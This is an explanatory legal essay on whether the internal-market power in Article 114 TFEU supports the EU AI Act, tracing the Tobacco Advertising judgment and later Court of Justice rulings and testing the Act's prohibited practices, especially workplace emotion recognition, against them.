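# The Tobacco Advertising judgment and the legal basis of the EU AI Act

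## What gives the EU the power to regulate AI?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a 2024 European Union law that bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others and aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU's legislature adopted it mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which lets the EU bring national laws into line so that a common market can work. Can that power support a law that keeps products off the market and protects people's rights? The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, faced a similar question in the Tobacco Advertising judgment of October 2000, in which it annulled a directive banning tobacco advertising because the same power did not cover it.

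### Conferral, legal basis and harmonisation

The EU may act only where the Treaties give it power, whereas a national parliament can usually legislate on anything its constitution does not rule out. This limit on the EU is the principle of conferral, set out in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), and it leaves every other power with the member states. Each EU law therefore needs a legal basis, meaning the Treaty article that gives the EU power to adopt it.

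The choice of Treaty article also determines how the law is passed, which *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly*, a journal article on the legal basis of the EU's digital finance laws, treats as constitutionally important. Under Article 114, the European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, legislate together. The Council needs only a qualified majority, so a government that opposes a measure can be outvoted. Under Article 115, the Council must be unanimous and can issue only directives, which each state then has to write into its own law. Article 352, a reserve power for cases where the Treaties provide no other, also requires unanimity. Under an expansive reading of Article 114, a member state therefore loses its veto as well as its freedom to legislate alone.

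Article 5 TEU contains two other principles that are easy to confuse with conferral. Subsidiarity concerns whether the EU should act at all when the member states could do the job, and proportionality concerns how far it should go. Recital 176 of the AI Act addresses both, on the basis that the scale and effects of AI call for action at EU level. Both principles apply only if the EU has the power to act, so a law that satisfies them is still invalid without a legal basis.

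Harmonisation, which the Treaty calls "approximation", means replacing differing national rules with common EU rules. Member states may go further than the EU rules under minimum harmonisation, but not under full harmonisation.

### The text of Article 114

Article 114(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the European Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws and administrative rules through measures that "have as their object the establishment and functioning of the internal market". The internal market is the area in which goods, persons, services and capital move freely between member states. Nearly every dispute about Article 114 is about whether a measure has that object, because almost any difference between national laws has some effect on trade, and a power to remove every such difference would leave little of the principle of conferral, which limits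 the EU to the powers that member states have given it in the treaties.

Article 114 opens with the words "Save where otherwise provided in the Treaties", which make it a residual power, so a more specific article should take precedence where one exists. *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly* argues that in practice Article 114 has instead become the default for digital legislation. Its examples include the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the regulation on crypto-assets and the AI Act.

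Paragraph 2 excludes three subjects from the power: tax, the free movement of persons, and the rights and interests of employed persons. The last exclusion could matter for the AI Act, which has rules on recruitment software and bans emotion recognition at work.

Paragraph 3 requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to start from a high level of protection when it proposes a measure under paragraph 1 on health, safety, the environment or consumers. Parliament and the Council must aim for the same level. A harmonising law may therefore pursue these interests as well as trade. Paragraph 3 does not list fundamental rights, but the AI Act's statement of purpose in Article 1, *Subject matter* (2024), uses the same phrase, "high level of protection", and adds fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law.

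The remaining paragraphs let member states depart from a harmonised rule under strict conditions. A state may keep an existing national law to protect the environment or the working environment, or on grounds listed in Article 36 TFEU, such as public morality, public security or health (paragraph 4). To introduce a new law, it needs new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state which arose after harmonisation (paragraph 5). In both cases the state must notify the Commission, which has six months to check for disguised trade restrictions and approve or reject the law. If the Commission doesn't decide in time, the law is treated as approved, but the Commission can extend the deadline by up to six months if the matter is complex and poses no danger to human health (paragraph 6).

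If the Commission approves a national exception, it must consider at once whether the EU rule needs changing (paragraph 7). It must do the same when a state reports a specific public health problem in a harmonised field (paragraph 8). Paragraph 9 lets the Commission and other member states take a state that abuses these exceptions directly to the Court. Paragraph 10 provides for safeguard clauses, under which states may take provisional measures subject to EU control. These provisions offer little to a government that wants stricter AI rules only to protect rights. Concern about rights could support a new national law under paragraph 5 only if it came with scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace.

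### What the Treaties leave out

No Treaty article mentions artificial intelligence. *The Good, the Bad, or the Ugly* finds that the Treaties give the EU no digital competence of any kind, and it proposes to fill this gap by reviving Article 352, which requires unanimity.

The Treaties also contain no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds the EU's institutions, and binds the member states when they implement EU law, but under Article 6(1) TEU it cannot extend the EU's powers. The Treaties do contain some narrower powers. Article 19 TFEU allows measures against discrimination if the Council is unanimous, and Article 16 TFEU allows rules on the protection of personal data under the ordinary legislative procedure. The preamble of the AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), cites only Articles 16 and 114 TFEU.

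### What the AI Act does, and what applies now

Parliament endorsed the final text of the AI Act in March 2024, and the Council did so in May. According to European Sources Online, the two institutions signed it on 13 June 2024, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its rules were to apply later. As a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies directly, so it needs no national laws to put it into effect.

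The Act sorts AI by risk. At the top are the prohibited practices of Article 5. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now counts nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception;
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
- social scoring;
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime;
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases;
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools;
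- biometric categorisation to infer certain protected characteristics;
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places;
- generating sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

The Act places high-risk systems one tier below the banned ones and allows them only if they meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as software in robot-assisted surgery. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as marking exams, sorting job applications and scoring people for credit. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Certain deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article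 27 before using the system.

The Act also imposes lighter transparency duties. For example, providers of image or text generators must mark the output as artificial. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the large models on which companies build chatbots and many other products.

In July 2026 Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It added the ninth ban. It also postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their supervisory authorities. Unlike the original Act, it cites only Article 114. The table shows the timetable under the amended Article 113, with the earlier dates from Article 113 as first adopted (2024).

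| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026; for marking by generators already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
| Ninth prohibited practice | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

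The rules on general-purpose models applied for a year before they could be enforced. They became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. In December 2026, all the bans, the transparency duties and the rules on models apply, but the high-risk requirements, which make up the bulk of the Act and include the fundamental rights impact assessment, do not.

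### The purpose in recitals 1 and 3

Recitals are the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. They impose no duties, but the Court consults them to determine a law's purpose, so recitals 1 and 3 of the AI Act serve as the legislature's argument for using Article 114.

The first purpose listed in Recital 1 of the AI Act is to improve the functioning of the internal market through a uniform legal framework for developing, selling and using AI systems. The same sentence adds the aims of promoting trustworthy AI, ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and supporting innovation. Under the second sentence, AI-based goods and services are to move freely across borders, and member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to.

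Recital 3 explains why Article 114 is the right basis for the Act. AI systems circulate easily across the EU, and some member states have "already explored" national rules to make AI safe and respectful of fundamental rights. If those rules diverge, they may fragment the market and leave companies unsure which law they must follow. Uniform obligations would prevent this and protect the public interest and individual rights equally across the EU. The recital is cautious, saying that fragmentation "may" happen and naming no national AI law and no product that a member state has turned away. It treats the protection of rights as part of the solution, on the theory that states will stop writing their own rules only if the common rule is strict enough to satisfy them.

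Recital 3 makes an exception for the Act's specific rules on three law-enforcement uses of AI: remote biometric identification, risk assessments of individuals and biometric categorisation. Those rules rely on Article 16, the data protection power. The rest of the Act, including the bans on social scoring and manipulation and nearly all of the high-risk regime, must rely on Article 114.

### How a challenge could reach the Court

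An EU law counts as valid until the Court of Justice rules otherwise, and no national court may declare it invalid. The direct way to challenge one is an action for annulment under Article 263 TFEU. *Direct Actions before the General Court* (Mertel, 2023) lists lack of competence first among the grounds for annulment, with a faulty legal basis as the example. Member states, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can sue without showing an interest in the case. A company must show that the law concerns it directly and individually, which is very hard with a law as general as the AI Act.

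Article 263 allows two months from publication to bring a challenge. Under the Court of Justice's *Rules of Procedure* (2012), that period starts at the end of the fourteenth day after publication in the Official Journal, and every applicant gets ten extra days on account of distance. The Official Journal published the AI Act on 12 July 2024, so the two months ran from the end of 26 July to 26 September. The ten extra days ended on 6 October, a Sunday, which moved the deadline to Monday 7 October 2024. For the amending regulation, published on 24 July 2026, the same calculation gives a deadline of 19 October 2026. An amendment reopens the time limit only for the provisions it changes and those that form a whole with them, so this second period might have let a government challenge the list of bans in Article 5, but probably not the entire Act.

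There is no public sign that any member state used either window. That leaves the indirect routes, which have no fixed deadline.

One way to challenge the Act is through the national courts. Article 267 TFEU lets them ask the Court of Justice about the validity of EU acts as well as their meaning, as the textbook chapter *Preliminary Rulings on the Interpretation of Union Law* notes. A company fined by a national authority could contest the fine in a national court, argue that the rule it was fined under exceeds Article 114, and ask the judge to refer the point. A judge who thinks the argument may be right must refer it. The Court bars such challenges from parties who could plainly have sued under Article 263 and let the deadline pass, but few companies are in that position.

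The other is the plea of illegality under Article 277 TFEU, which a party raises in a case already before the EU courts. Suppose the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them, fines a provider. The provider can challenge the fine and argue in the same case that the underlying rule lacks a legal basis. If the plea succeeds, the Court disapplies the rule in that case and annuls the fine, but the rule itself remains in force.

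So far the AI Act has reached the Court only on questions of interpretation. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two references from the Sofia District Court that are, to the author's knowledge, the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. In Case C-806/24, described in Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), a telecoms company is pursuing a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer wants to know how the company's software calculated the charges. Many of the 17 questions concern Article 86, the right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems.

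Case C-245/25 is a dispute between two insurers in which a court-appointed expert used software to prepare a report. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* reproduces the ten questions referred in the case, and the EU's power to adopt the AI Act is not disputed in any of them. One is whether a national court may refer questions about provisions that have entered into force but do not yet apply. The answer could affect how soon anyone can contest the high-risk rules, the first of which start to apply in December 2027.

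## Why did the Court annul the tobacco advertising directive, and how has it applied the test since?

In October 1998 Germany brought an action for annulment against Directive 98/43, the tobacco advertising directive, which Parliament and the Council had adopted that July despite German opposition. Until 1987 most harmonising laws needed unanimity in the Council. In *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* (2011), Weatherill traces lawsuits like Germany's to the rise of qualified majority voting, which gave outvoted governments a reason to sue.

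### The ban and Germany's objections

The directive banned all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products in the EU, apart from television advertising, which a 1989 directive already covered. Its definition of advertising took in any commercial communication with the aim or effect of promoting tobacco, including the use of cigarette brands and logos to get round the ban. It also banned promotional giveaways. The exemptions were narrow:

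- communications within the tobacco trade;
- the display of products and prices at the point of sale;
- advertising aimed at customers in tobacco shops;
- publications from outside the EU that were not mainly intended for the EU market.

Member states could set stricter rules to protect health, a freedom that later counted against the directive.

Germany argued that tobacco advertising was essentially a national business, with hardly any cross-border market to improve. According to its submissions, set out in the judgment of the Court of Justice (2000), trade between member states in posters, parasols, ashtrays and cinema advertising was practically non-existent. Newspapers and magazines did cross borders, but well under 5% of magazines went to other member states, and German daily papers got only 0.04% of their advertising revenue from tobacco in 1997. Germany added that governments were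 not turning foreign papers away. Belgian and Irish law expressly admitted imported papers with tobacco advertising, and attempts to stop them in the French courts had failed. Point-of-sale advertising, the only kind the directive still allowed, made up just 2% of the industry's advertising spending, so Germany considered the directive a total ban in practice, which would close down a market rather than open one.

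Germany also argued that Article 114 (then Article 100a) could not be used because the directive's "centre of gravity" was public health. The Treaty's separate article on health expressly excluded any harmonisation of national health laws.

Parliament and the Council, supported by the Commission, France, Finland and the United Kingdom, replied that health was only a secondary aim of the directive. The Commission accepted that health was the main or even the sole aim of the national advertising laws, but argued that it became secondary once the EU set out to harmonise them. The British government argued that ranking the directive's health and market aims was unworkable because they were inseparable. The institutions also pointed to earlier directives under the same article that banned things outright, such as dangerous substances.

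### The Court's test

The Court ruled for Germany on 5 October 2000. It first considered the Treaty's exclusion of harmonisation of national health laws (paragraphs 77 to 79). It held that a law adopted under another Treaty article may still affect health, because the Treaty makes health part of all EU policies, but that the legislature may not use another article to get around the exclusion.

Article 114 gives no "general power to regulate the internal market" (paragraph 83). A measure must be intended to improve the conditions for the market's establishment and functioning. The Court based this requirement on both the article's wording and the principle of conferral.

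The measure must also "genuinely" have that object (paragraph 84). Differences between national laws and an abstract risk that they will obstruct trade or distort competition are not enough. If they were, the Court would have almost nothing left to review. The Court must therefore check whether a measure in fact pursues the aims the legislature stated (paragraph 85).

The legislature may act before any obstacle to trade exists, but the obstacle must be likely and the measure must be designed to prevent it (paragraph 86).

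Once a measure meets these conditions, it does not matter that public health was "a decisive factor" in the legislature's choices (paragraph 88). Germany's centre-of-gravity plea therefore failed, although Germany won the case. The Court asked only whether the directive did enough for the market, without ranking the directive's aims or considering whether health outweighed trade.

### How the directive failed it

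A ban on tobacco advertising in newspapers and magazines could have passed the Court's test (paragraphs 97 and 98). The Court accepted that no member state was blocking imported papers, but national advertising laws were getting stricter, which made future obstacles to trade probable. Under a common ban, no state would have a reason to stop a foreign paper because of its tobacco advertisements.

This reasoning did not apply to posters, parasols, ashtrays and cinema spots, because banning them did not help trade in them (paragraph 99). A directive may include bans that do not help trade if they are necessary to stop people circumventing a ban that does (paragraph 100). The Court thought it "quite clear" that these bans were not necessary for that purpose, and did not explain further. As Weatherill observes, its view of posters and parasols appears to rest on Germany's submission that there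 was hardly any cross-border trade in them.

Directive 98/43 also lacked a free-movement clause, which would have stopped member states from blocking products that complied with the directive (paragraphs 101 to 104). Earlier directives on cigarette labelling and tar contained such a clause, even though they let states adopt stricter rules in the general interest.

The remaining possible justification was that the directive removed distortions of competition. The Court held that these distortions must be appreciable, because otherwise the legislature's powers would be "practically unlimited" (paragraphs 106 and 107). Advertising agencies in states with looser rules enjoyed economies of scale and higher profits, but the effect on competition was remote and indirect. The case was stronger for sponsorship, because sports events moved when some states banned it and others allowed it, with considerable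 consequences for the businesses around them. This could justify a ban on certain forms of sponsorship, but not a ban on all advertising (paragraphs 109 to 111).

In states with strict advertising rules, cigarette makers could compete only on price. The Court did not regard this as a distortion, because the restriction applied to every company in those states and the directive would have extended it to the whole EU (paragraph 113).

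Parts of the ban could have been lawful, but the Court annulled all of it because the directive contained one general prohibition, with no separate ban on press advertising or event sponsorship that could stand alone. Saving the lawful parts would have required the Court to rewrite the text, which it held was the legislature's job (paragraph 117). It did not decide Germany's other arguments, including those on proportionality, subsidiarity and fundamental rights.

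### British American Tobacco and the ban on oral tobacco

The judgment was the first in which the Court annulled a harmonising law for exceeding the legislature's power, and tobacco companies soon tried to repeat Germany's success. In *British American Tobacco* (C-491/01), decided in 2002, they challenged Directive 2001/37, which limited the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide yields of cigarettes and required large health warnings. The Court upheld the directive because public concern about smoking made it likely that states would adopt new and differing rules, and because this directive, unlike the advertising one, had a free-movement clause.

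The case also shows how the circumvention rule works in practice. The Court accepted that the yield limits could cover even cigarettes made for export outside the EU, as a way to stop them from being brought back illegally. Weatherill complains that the Court did not respond to the companies' argument that the warnings were so large that a pack could fit them in the languages of only a few countries.

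Directive 2001/37 also banned oral tobacco such as snus, which users place under the lip in small portions. Sweden was exempt under its accession terms. In 2004 the Court upheld the ban in *Swedish Match* (C-210/03) and *Arnold André* (C-434/02), even though banning a product seems the opposite of free movement.

The Court explained that the legislature may choose how to harmonise national laws. It may require all states to allow a product, allow it on conditions, or prohibit it, even permanently. Some states had already banned oral tobacco, and more were likely to follow. Because tobacco products cross borders in large volumes, the existing bans obstructed real trade, whereas Germany had shown that there was hardly any trade in advertising posters.

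A uniform ban poses a difficulty because it removes the differences between national laws by ending the trade. Weatherill argues that the ban on snus, taken alone, contradicts the ruling on parasols and ashtrays. The ban is easier to defend as part of a wider scheme that bans some tobacco products and lets the rest circulate, much as product safety law bans unsafe goods to help the market in safe ones. Geelhoed, the Advocate General in the case, argued that a ban could reduce the cost of enforcing the rules, including those on related products. The Court did not spell out any such scheme. Weatherill worries that this reading rewards the legislature for writing broad laws, since a ban is less likely to be annulled as part of a large regime than on its own.

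### The 2006 judgment

The European Parliament and the Council replaced the annulled directive with the narrower *Directive 2003/33/EC* (2003). It bans tobacco advertising in the press, on the radio and online, as well as tobacco sponsorship of radio programmes and of events with cross-border effects. It does not cover advertising on posters, parasols and ashtrays or in cinemas. Article 8 added the free-movement clause that the annulled directive lacked.

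Germany sued again, in what the Court of Justice noted was its third action against a tobacco directive. It had filed the second, against Directive 2001/37, too late, and it lost the third on the merits. According to the Court of Justice's *The Court Dismisses the Action Brought by Germany* (2006), differing national rules on advertising already impeded trade and created an appreciable risk of distorted competition.

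Germany had objected that the ban covered local papers that never leave the country. The Court loosened the test in response, holding that a measure that genuinely aims to improve the market needs no actual link with cross-border trade in every situation it covers. An exemption for local and regional papers would have made the scope of the ban uncertain. The Court did limit the ban by reading "printed publications" to mean newspapers, periodicals and magazines, which excluded posters, telephone directories and the bulletins of local associations.

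### Roaming charges, seal products and menthol

In *Vodafone* (C-58/08), decided in 2010, the Court applied the test outside the tobacco cases. Mobile operators challenged a regulation that capped wholesale and retail charges for roaming calls. The high prices came from the operators' own commercial decisions, not from differing national laws. The Court nevertheless treated the caps as preventive harmonisation, because states were under pressure to act on prices and would probably do so differently.

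Advocate General Maduro did not think the conditions for preventive harmonisation were met. One argument put forward in the case was that states were unlikely to impose national caps, because a state that did so would burden its own companies and protect only consumers from elsewhere. The Court did not address that argument. Weatherill points out that the Court's evidence came from the EU institutions themselves: the regulation's recitals, the Commission's explanatory memorandum and impact assessment, and what the Commission told the judges at the hearing.

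In *Inuit* (C-398/13 P), Inuit organisations and others challenged the EU's restrictions on seal products through a plea of illegality. With narrow exceptions, Regulation 1007/2009 allows the sale only of products from traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. It therefore closes most of a market in order to free a small part. In 2015 the Court accepted Article 114 as the legal basis, even though the regulation's main concern is animal welfare, which is not among the interests that Article 114(3) lists. The Court also held that the legal basis must be assessed against national laws as they stand when the legislature adopts a measure, even if those laws differed less when the Commission proposed it.

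*Philip Morris* (C-547/14, 2016) concerned Directive 2014/40, which bans cigarettes with a characterising flavour, including menthol, and requires health warnings to cover 65% of the front and back of the pack. The Court found that national rules on flavours were likely to diverge, partly because guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention recommended that states restrict flavourings but left them to decide how.

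The directive also lets states add packaging rules, such as plain packaging, and the companies argued that this defeated free movement. The Court replied that the legislature may harmonise some aspects of a product and leave others to the states. States may not block a pack over the harmonised aspects, but they may regulate the rest. After *Philip Morris*, a free-movement clause therefore need not cover every aspect of a product.

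### A limit or a "drafting guide"?

The 2000 judgment may no longer restrain the legislature. Weatherill argues that it has become a "drafting guide". The test depends on vague words such as "genuinely", "likely" and "appreciable". The legislature copies them into the recitals of its next law, and the Court then treats the recitals as evidence that the law meets the test. Supporting evidence often comes from governments that voted for the law. In *Alliance for Natural Health*, a 2005 case on food supplements, the Court cited a substantial number of complaints from businesses but does not appear to have looked at any of them.

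On Weatherill's account, the 1998 directive failed because of lazy drafting. It was four pages long and did not explain why its ban was so broad. He suggests that the legislature only needed to assert that states were about to adopt differing rules on ashtrays and parasols, and to link these to obstacles to trade. He puts much of the blame on the Treaty, because its concept of an internal market is so broad that judges have no firm standard to apply. A prediction that national laws would have diverged is also very hard to disprove.

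Weatherill wrote before the rulings in *Inuit* and *Philip Morris*, and both fit his pattern. The best evidence against him is that Parliament and the Council did not re-enact the full ban in 2003, as they could have done if better recitals were enough. They dropped a large part of it, including the ban on advertising on ashtrays, and the Council addressed that part in a non-binding recommendation. The legislature's run of victories in court also doesn't show that the limit has no effect, since a proposal that its own lawyers stop never produces a judgment.

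In 2006 the Court also held that Article 114 could not support a regulation creating the European Cooperative Society, because a new type of company that exists alongside the national ones does not harmonise anything (C-436/03). So the limit does seem to bind where there is little cross-border trade or nothing to harmonise. It is much weaker where trade is substantial and national laws plausibly differ, as in most of the cases Weatherill criticises.

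His article belongs to a longer debate about competence creep, the critics' term for the gradual growth of EU power beyond what the Treaties confer. In December 2001 EU leaders singled out Article 114 and the reserve power in Article 352 for review. During the treaty negotiations that followed, some delegates wanted to write the Court's test into Article 114, according to Slater's *Scope of EC Harmonising Powers Revisited*. Others proposed a closed list of EU powers, a veto for national parliaments or a special court for disputes over competence.

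None of this made it into the Lisbon Treaty of 2009. The treaty instead gave national parliaments the right to object to draft laws on subsidiarity grounds, and enough objections force the Commission to reconsider. Weatherill welcomes the idea but regrets that it adds no political check on whether Article 114 covers a law. He also sees good reasons for rejecting a rigid list, which would have made it harder for the EU to pursue its Treaty objectives.

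### Annulments since 2000

Directive 98/43 appears to be the only harmonising law the Court has annulled for exceeding the internal-market power. In the nearest case, from May 2006, the Court annulled a Council decision that relied on Article 114 to conclude an agreement with the United States on airline passenger data (C-317/04 and C-318/04). The transfers served public security and criminal law enforcement, so the internal-market power did not cover them. Three years later the Court upheld a directive that made telecoms companies retain their customers' data, because it regulated the companies' activities and not those of the police (C-301/06). The Court struck that directive down in 2014, but for violating fundamental rights.

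Hungary's challenge to the European Media Freedom Act could test the limit again. In July 2024 Hungary asked the Court to annul the Act, a regulation on media services based on Article 114. Its arguments, summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-486/24* (2024), resemble Germany's. Hungary contends that the regulation's real main aim is to foster democracy and the rule of law, that the text does not show which obstacles to trade it removes, and that differences between national rules are not enough to justify using Article 114. The case was still pending in January 2026, when the campaign group Liberties (2026) prepared an observation on it. *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services* (Cole, 2026) listed the case that May without reporting a ruling.

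## Do the AI Act's bans serve the internal market?

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained four bans. Parliament secured four more, and wider wording for some of the original ones, according to García Majado's *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*. The ninth ban, added in July 2026, is set out in points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

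| Prohibited practice | In the 2021 proposal? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Yes, but only subliminal techniques | Article 114 |
| Exploitation of vulnerabilities | Yes, but only age and disability | Article 114 |
| Social scoring | Yes, but only by public authorities | Article 114 |
| Individual crime prediction | No | Article 16 for use, Article 114 for sale |
| Scraping of facial images | No | Article 114 |
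| Emotion recognition at work and school | No | Article 114 |
| Biometric categorisation | No | Article 16 for police use, otherwise Article 114 |
| Live biometric identification by police | Yes | Article 16 |
| Non-consensual intimate material | Added in 2026 | Article 114 |
| Child sexual abuse material | Added in 2026 | Article 114 |

Most of the original bans cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The ban on live identification covers only use, so companies may still sell such systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that Article 5 prohibits practices rather than technologies.

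### The argument from posters and ashtrays

A critic could turn the Tobacco Advertising judgment against the bans that rest on Article 114. The argument is an inference from the judgment, and the Court has never considered it:

1. A measure under Article 114 must prevent likely obstacles to free movement or remove appreciable distortions of competition.
2. A ban ends trade in whatever it covers.
3. Some prohibited practices involved little cross-border trade, and there were few national rules on them to harmonise.
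4. The bans on those practices therefore resemble the ban on tobacco advertising on posters and ashtrays, and exceed Article 114.

It is settled law that an internal market measure must address an obstacle to trade or a distortion of competition. It is less clear whether the Court would apply this test to the AI Act as a whole or to each ban. In 2000 it examined the advertising media separately, but in 2006 it held that a measure need not have a link with trade in every situation it covers. A critic of the bans needs the Court to follow the 2000 approach, which the 2006 ruling doesn't exclude. The local newspapers in the 2006 case were hard to separate from papers that crossed borders. Social scoring is easier to separate because it has its own definition and its own point in Article 5.

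Although a ban ends trade in what it covers, the Court upheld the ban on oral tobacco. Defenders could add that Article 5 leaves the technology on sale for other purposes, but this gives them limited support, because the Court annulled the 1998 directive even though it left posters and ashtrays on sale.

### Were national rules diverging?

The answer therefore depends largely on how far national rules differed, or were about to differ. The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 gave three examples of national initiatives. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body, had proposed five levels of regulation, with a complete ban for the most dangerous systems. Denmark had a prototype of a data ethics seal, and Malta had a voluntary certification scheme. None of these was a binding ban, although the German proposal suggests that a ban was conceivable.

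Italy went further in December 2021, when its parliament suspended the use of facial recognition cameras in public places, with an exception for fighting crime. The moratorium came after the Commission's proposal, but it still counts under the *Inuit* ruling because the legislature adopted the Act only in 2024. The moratorium is good evidence for common rules on facial recognition, but little evidence for common rules on manipulation, social scoring or emotion recognition.

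The Commission's 2021 impact assessment may contain further evidence of fragmentation in general, and the Court relied on such a document in *Vodafone*. But the assessment was not written to justify the list of bans that Parliament and the Council adopted. It accompanied a proposal that lacked four of the original eight bans and limited the ban on social scoring to public authorities.

The evidence of political pressure is better. García Majado records that the European Data Protection Board, in which the national data protection authorities sit, recommended further bans in 2021, and that 123 organisations signed a civil society statement on the proposal. Pressure on governments helped the EU's case in *Vodafone*, but these campaigners wanted an EU ban, so their pressure is weaker evidence that national bans were coming.

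The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that EU media law already prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications, and Pappalardo (2025), in *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation*, finds that some Article 5 bans resemble existing rules on unfair commercial practices. Data protection authorities had also acted against some of the practices before the AI Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A critic can say that this left less divergence for the Act to remove. A defender can reply that the directive on unfair commercial practices rests on the internal-market power, so that power has already been used to ban manipulating consumers.

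The link to cross-border trade is stronger for some bans than for others. The original proposal banned social scoring by public authorities, which is hardly a trade, although authorities may buy the software from companies abroad. García Majado explains that the final ban also covers private bodies because they too can harm fundamental rights. *Europäisches Gesetz über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Harta and Kullas, 2021), an analysis for the German think tank cep, had called for that extension, pointing to social media and cloud companies. The extension was meant to protect people, but it also strengthened the ban's link with the internal market, since companies can sell scoring services across borders.

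The bans added in 2026 are easier to connect to trade, because image generators reach users across the EU through the internet, but the EU's amending regulation hardly mentions this. Its recitals on the new bans describe harm to women and children and an "urgent need for an explicit regulatory prohibition". The closest they come to a market reason is that providers and deployers need clarity about their obligations, and they identify no conflict between national laws.

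The design of the new bans is easier to defend than the recitals. A provider may not sell a system that is intended to produce the prohibited material, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly produces it. A general image generator with good safeguards stays on the market, so for most providers the ban works much like a product safety requirement.

### One common ban instead of many

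The best reply to the critics is that banning a practice may help trade in other AI systems, whether or not the practice itself is traded. Smuha writes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the Act's limit on national restrictions eases trade and protects a single European market. The bans may be part of what governments get in return for accepting that limit. A government that has a common ban on social scoring has less reason to write its own, which might be broader and catch ordinary credit scoring.

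Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, feared that maximum harmonisation would pre-empt legitimate national AI policy. Although this is a criticism of the draft, it helps defend the legal basis, because the purpose of Article 114 is to replace national rules with common ones.

This reply has no obvious limit, because the legislature could describe almost any ban as a condition of free movement for everything else. In 2000 the Court made only a narrow exception, for bans that prevent circumvention. The oral tobacco rulings are more permissive, but in those cases some states had already banned the product.

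### Emotion recognition at work

The ban on emotion recognition at work shows how the test might apply. It covers AI that infers people's emotions, for example from their faces or voices, unless it is used for medical or safety reasons.

Cross-border trade in the software is plausible, because a vendor can supply it remotely and an employer with offices in several states may want one product for all of them. In this respect the ban is very different from the ban on tobacco advertising on ashtrays, which the Court found did nothing to facilitate trade.

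It is harder to show that diverging national laws would create an obstacle. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets member states adopt more specific rules on employees' data, so divergence was possible. But recital 44 justifies the ban by citing the systems' poor reliability, their intrusiveness and the imbalance of power at work. García Majado asks why poor reliability should matter only at work and in education, when the imbalance is even greater in migration and policing. Her criticism is about consistency, but it also bears on the legal basis, because it suggests that the legislature set the ban's scope to protect vulnerable people rather than to address a problem in the market.

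The ban must also help to prevent the obstacle. Under a common ban, a vendor faces one rule instead of 27 different ones, but still cannot sell a system for the banned use anywhere in the EU. The ban could benefit the market for other uses if it discourages governments from restricting those that remain lawful, such as analysing customers' voices in a call centre. That benefit would be limited in the workplace, because the Act lets member states adopt rules more favourable to employees.

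Preventing distortion of competition adds little to the case for the ban's legal basis. Employers in permissive states might monitor staff more cheaply, but without figures their advantage looks as remote as that of the advertising agencies in Tobacco Advertising. The ban also does not seem necessary to prevent circumvention of another ban. It is vulnerable under the reasoning in Tobacco Advertising but probably survives under the later case law, provided the Court accepts that national restrictions were likely.

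Article 114(2) excludes rules on the "rights and interests of employed persons". The exclusion can't cover every law that protects workers, because the EU's machinery regulation rests on Article 114 and protects the people who operate machines. But that regulation mainly governs how manufacturers design machines, while a directive under what is now Article 153 TFEU, the power over working conditions, governs how employers use them. By analogy, Article 114 fits the ban on selling emotion recognition for the workplace better than the ban on employers using it.

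The Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, the same year as the AI Act, supports the analogy. It bars delivery apps and similar platforms from using automated systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Parliament and the Council based it on Articles 153 and 16, not on Article 114. However, Article 153 could not have been the legal basis for the AI Act's ban, because it allows only directives that set minimum standards.

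According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Ireland's draft implementing law, published in February 2026, would have the Workplace Relations Commission, the country's employment-law body, enforce the workplace bans. This shows that the bans fit naturally into employment law, though a national choice of regulator doesn't settle the EU legal basis.

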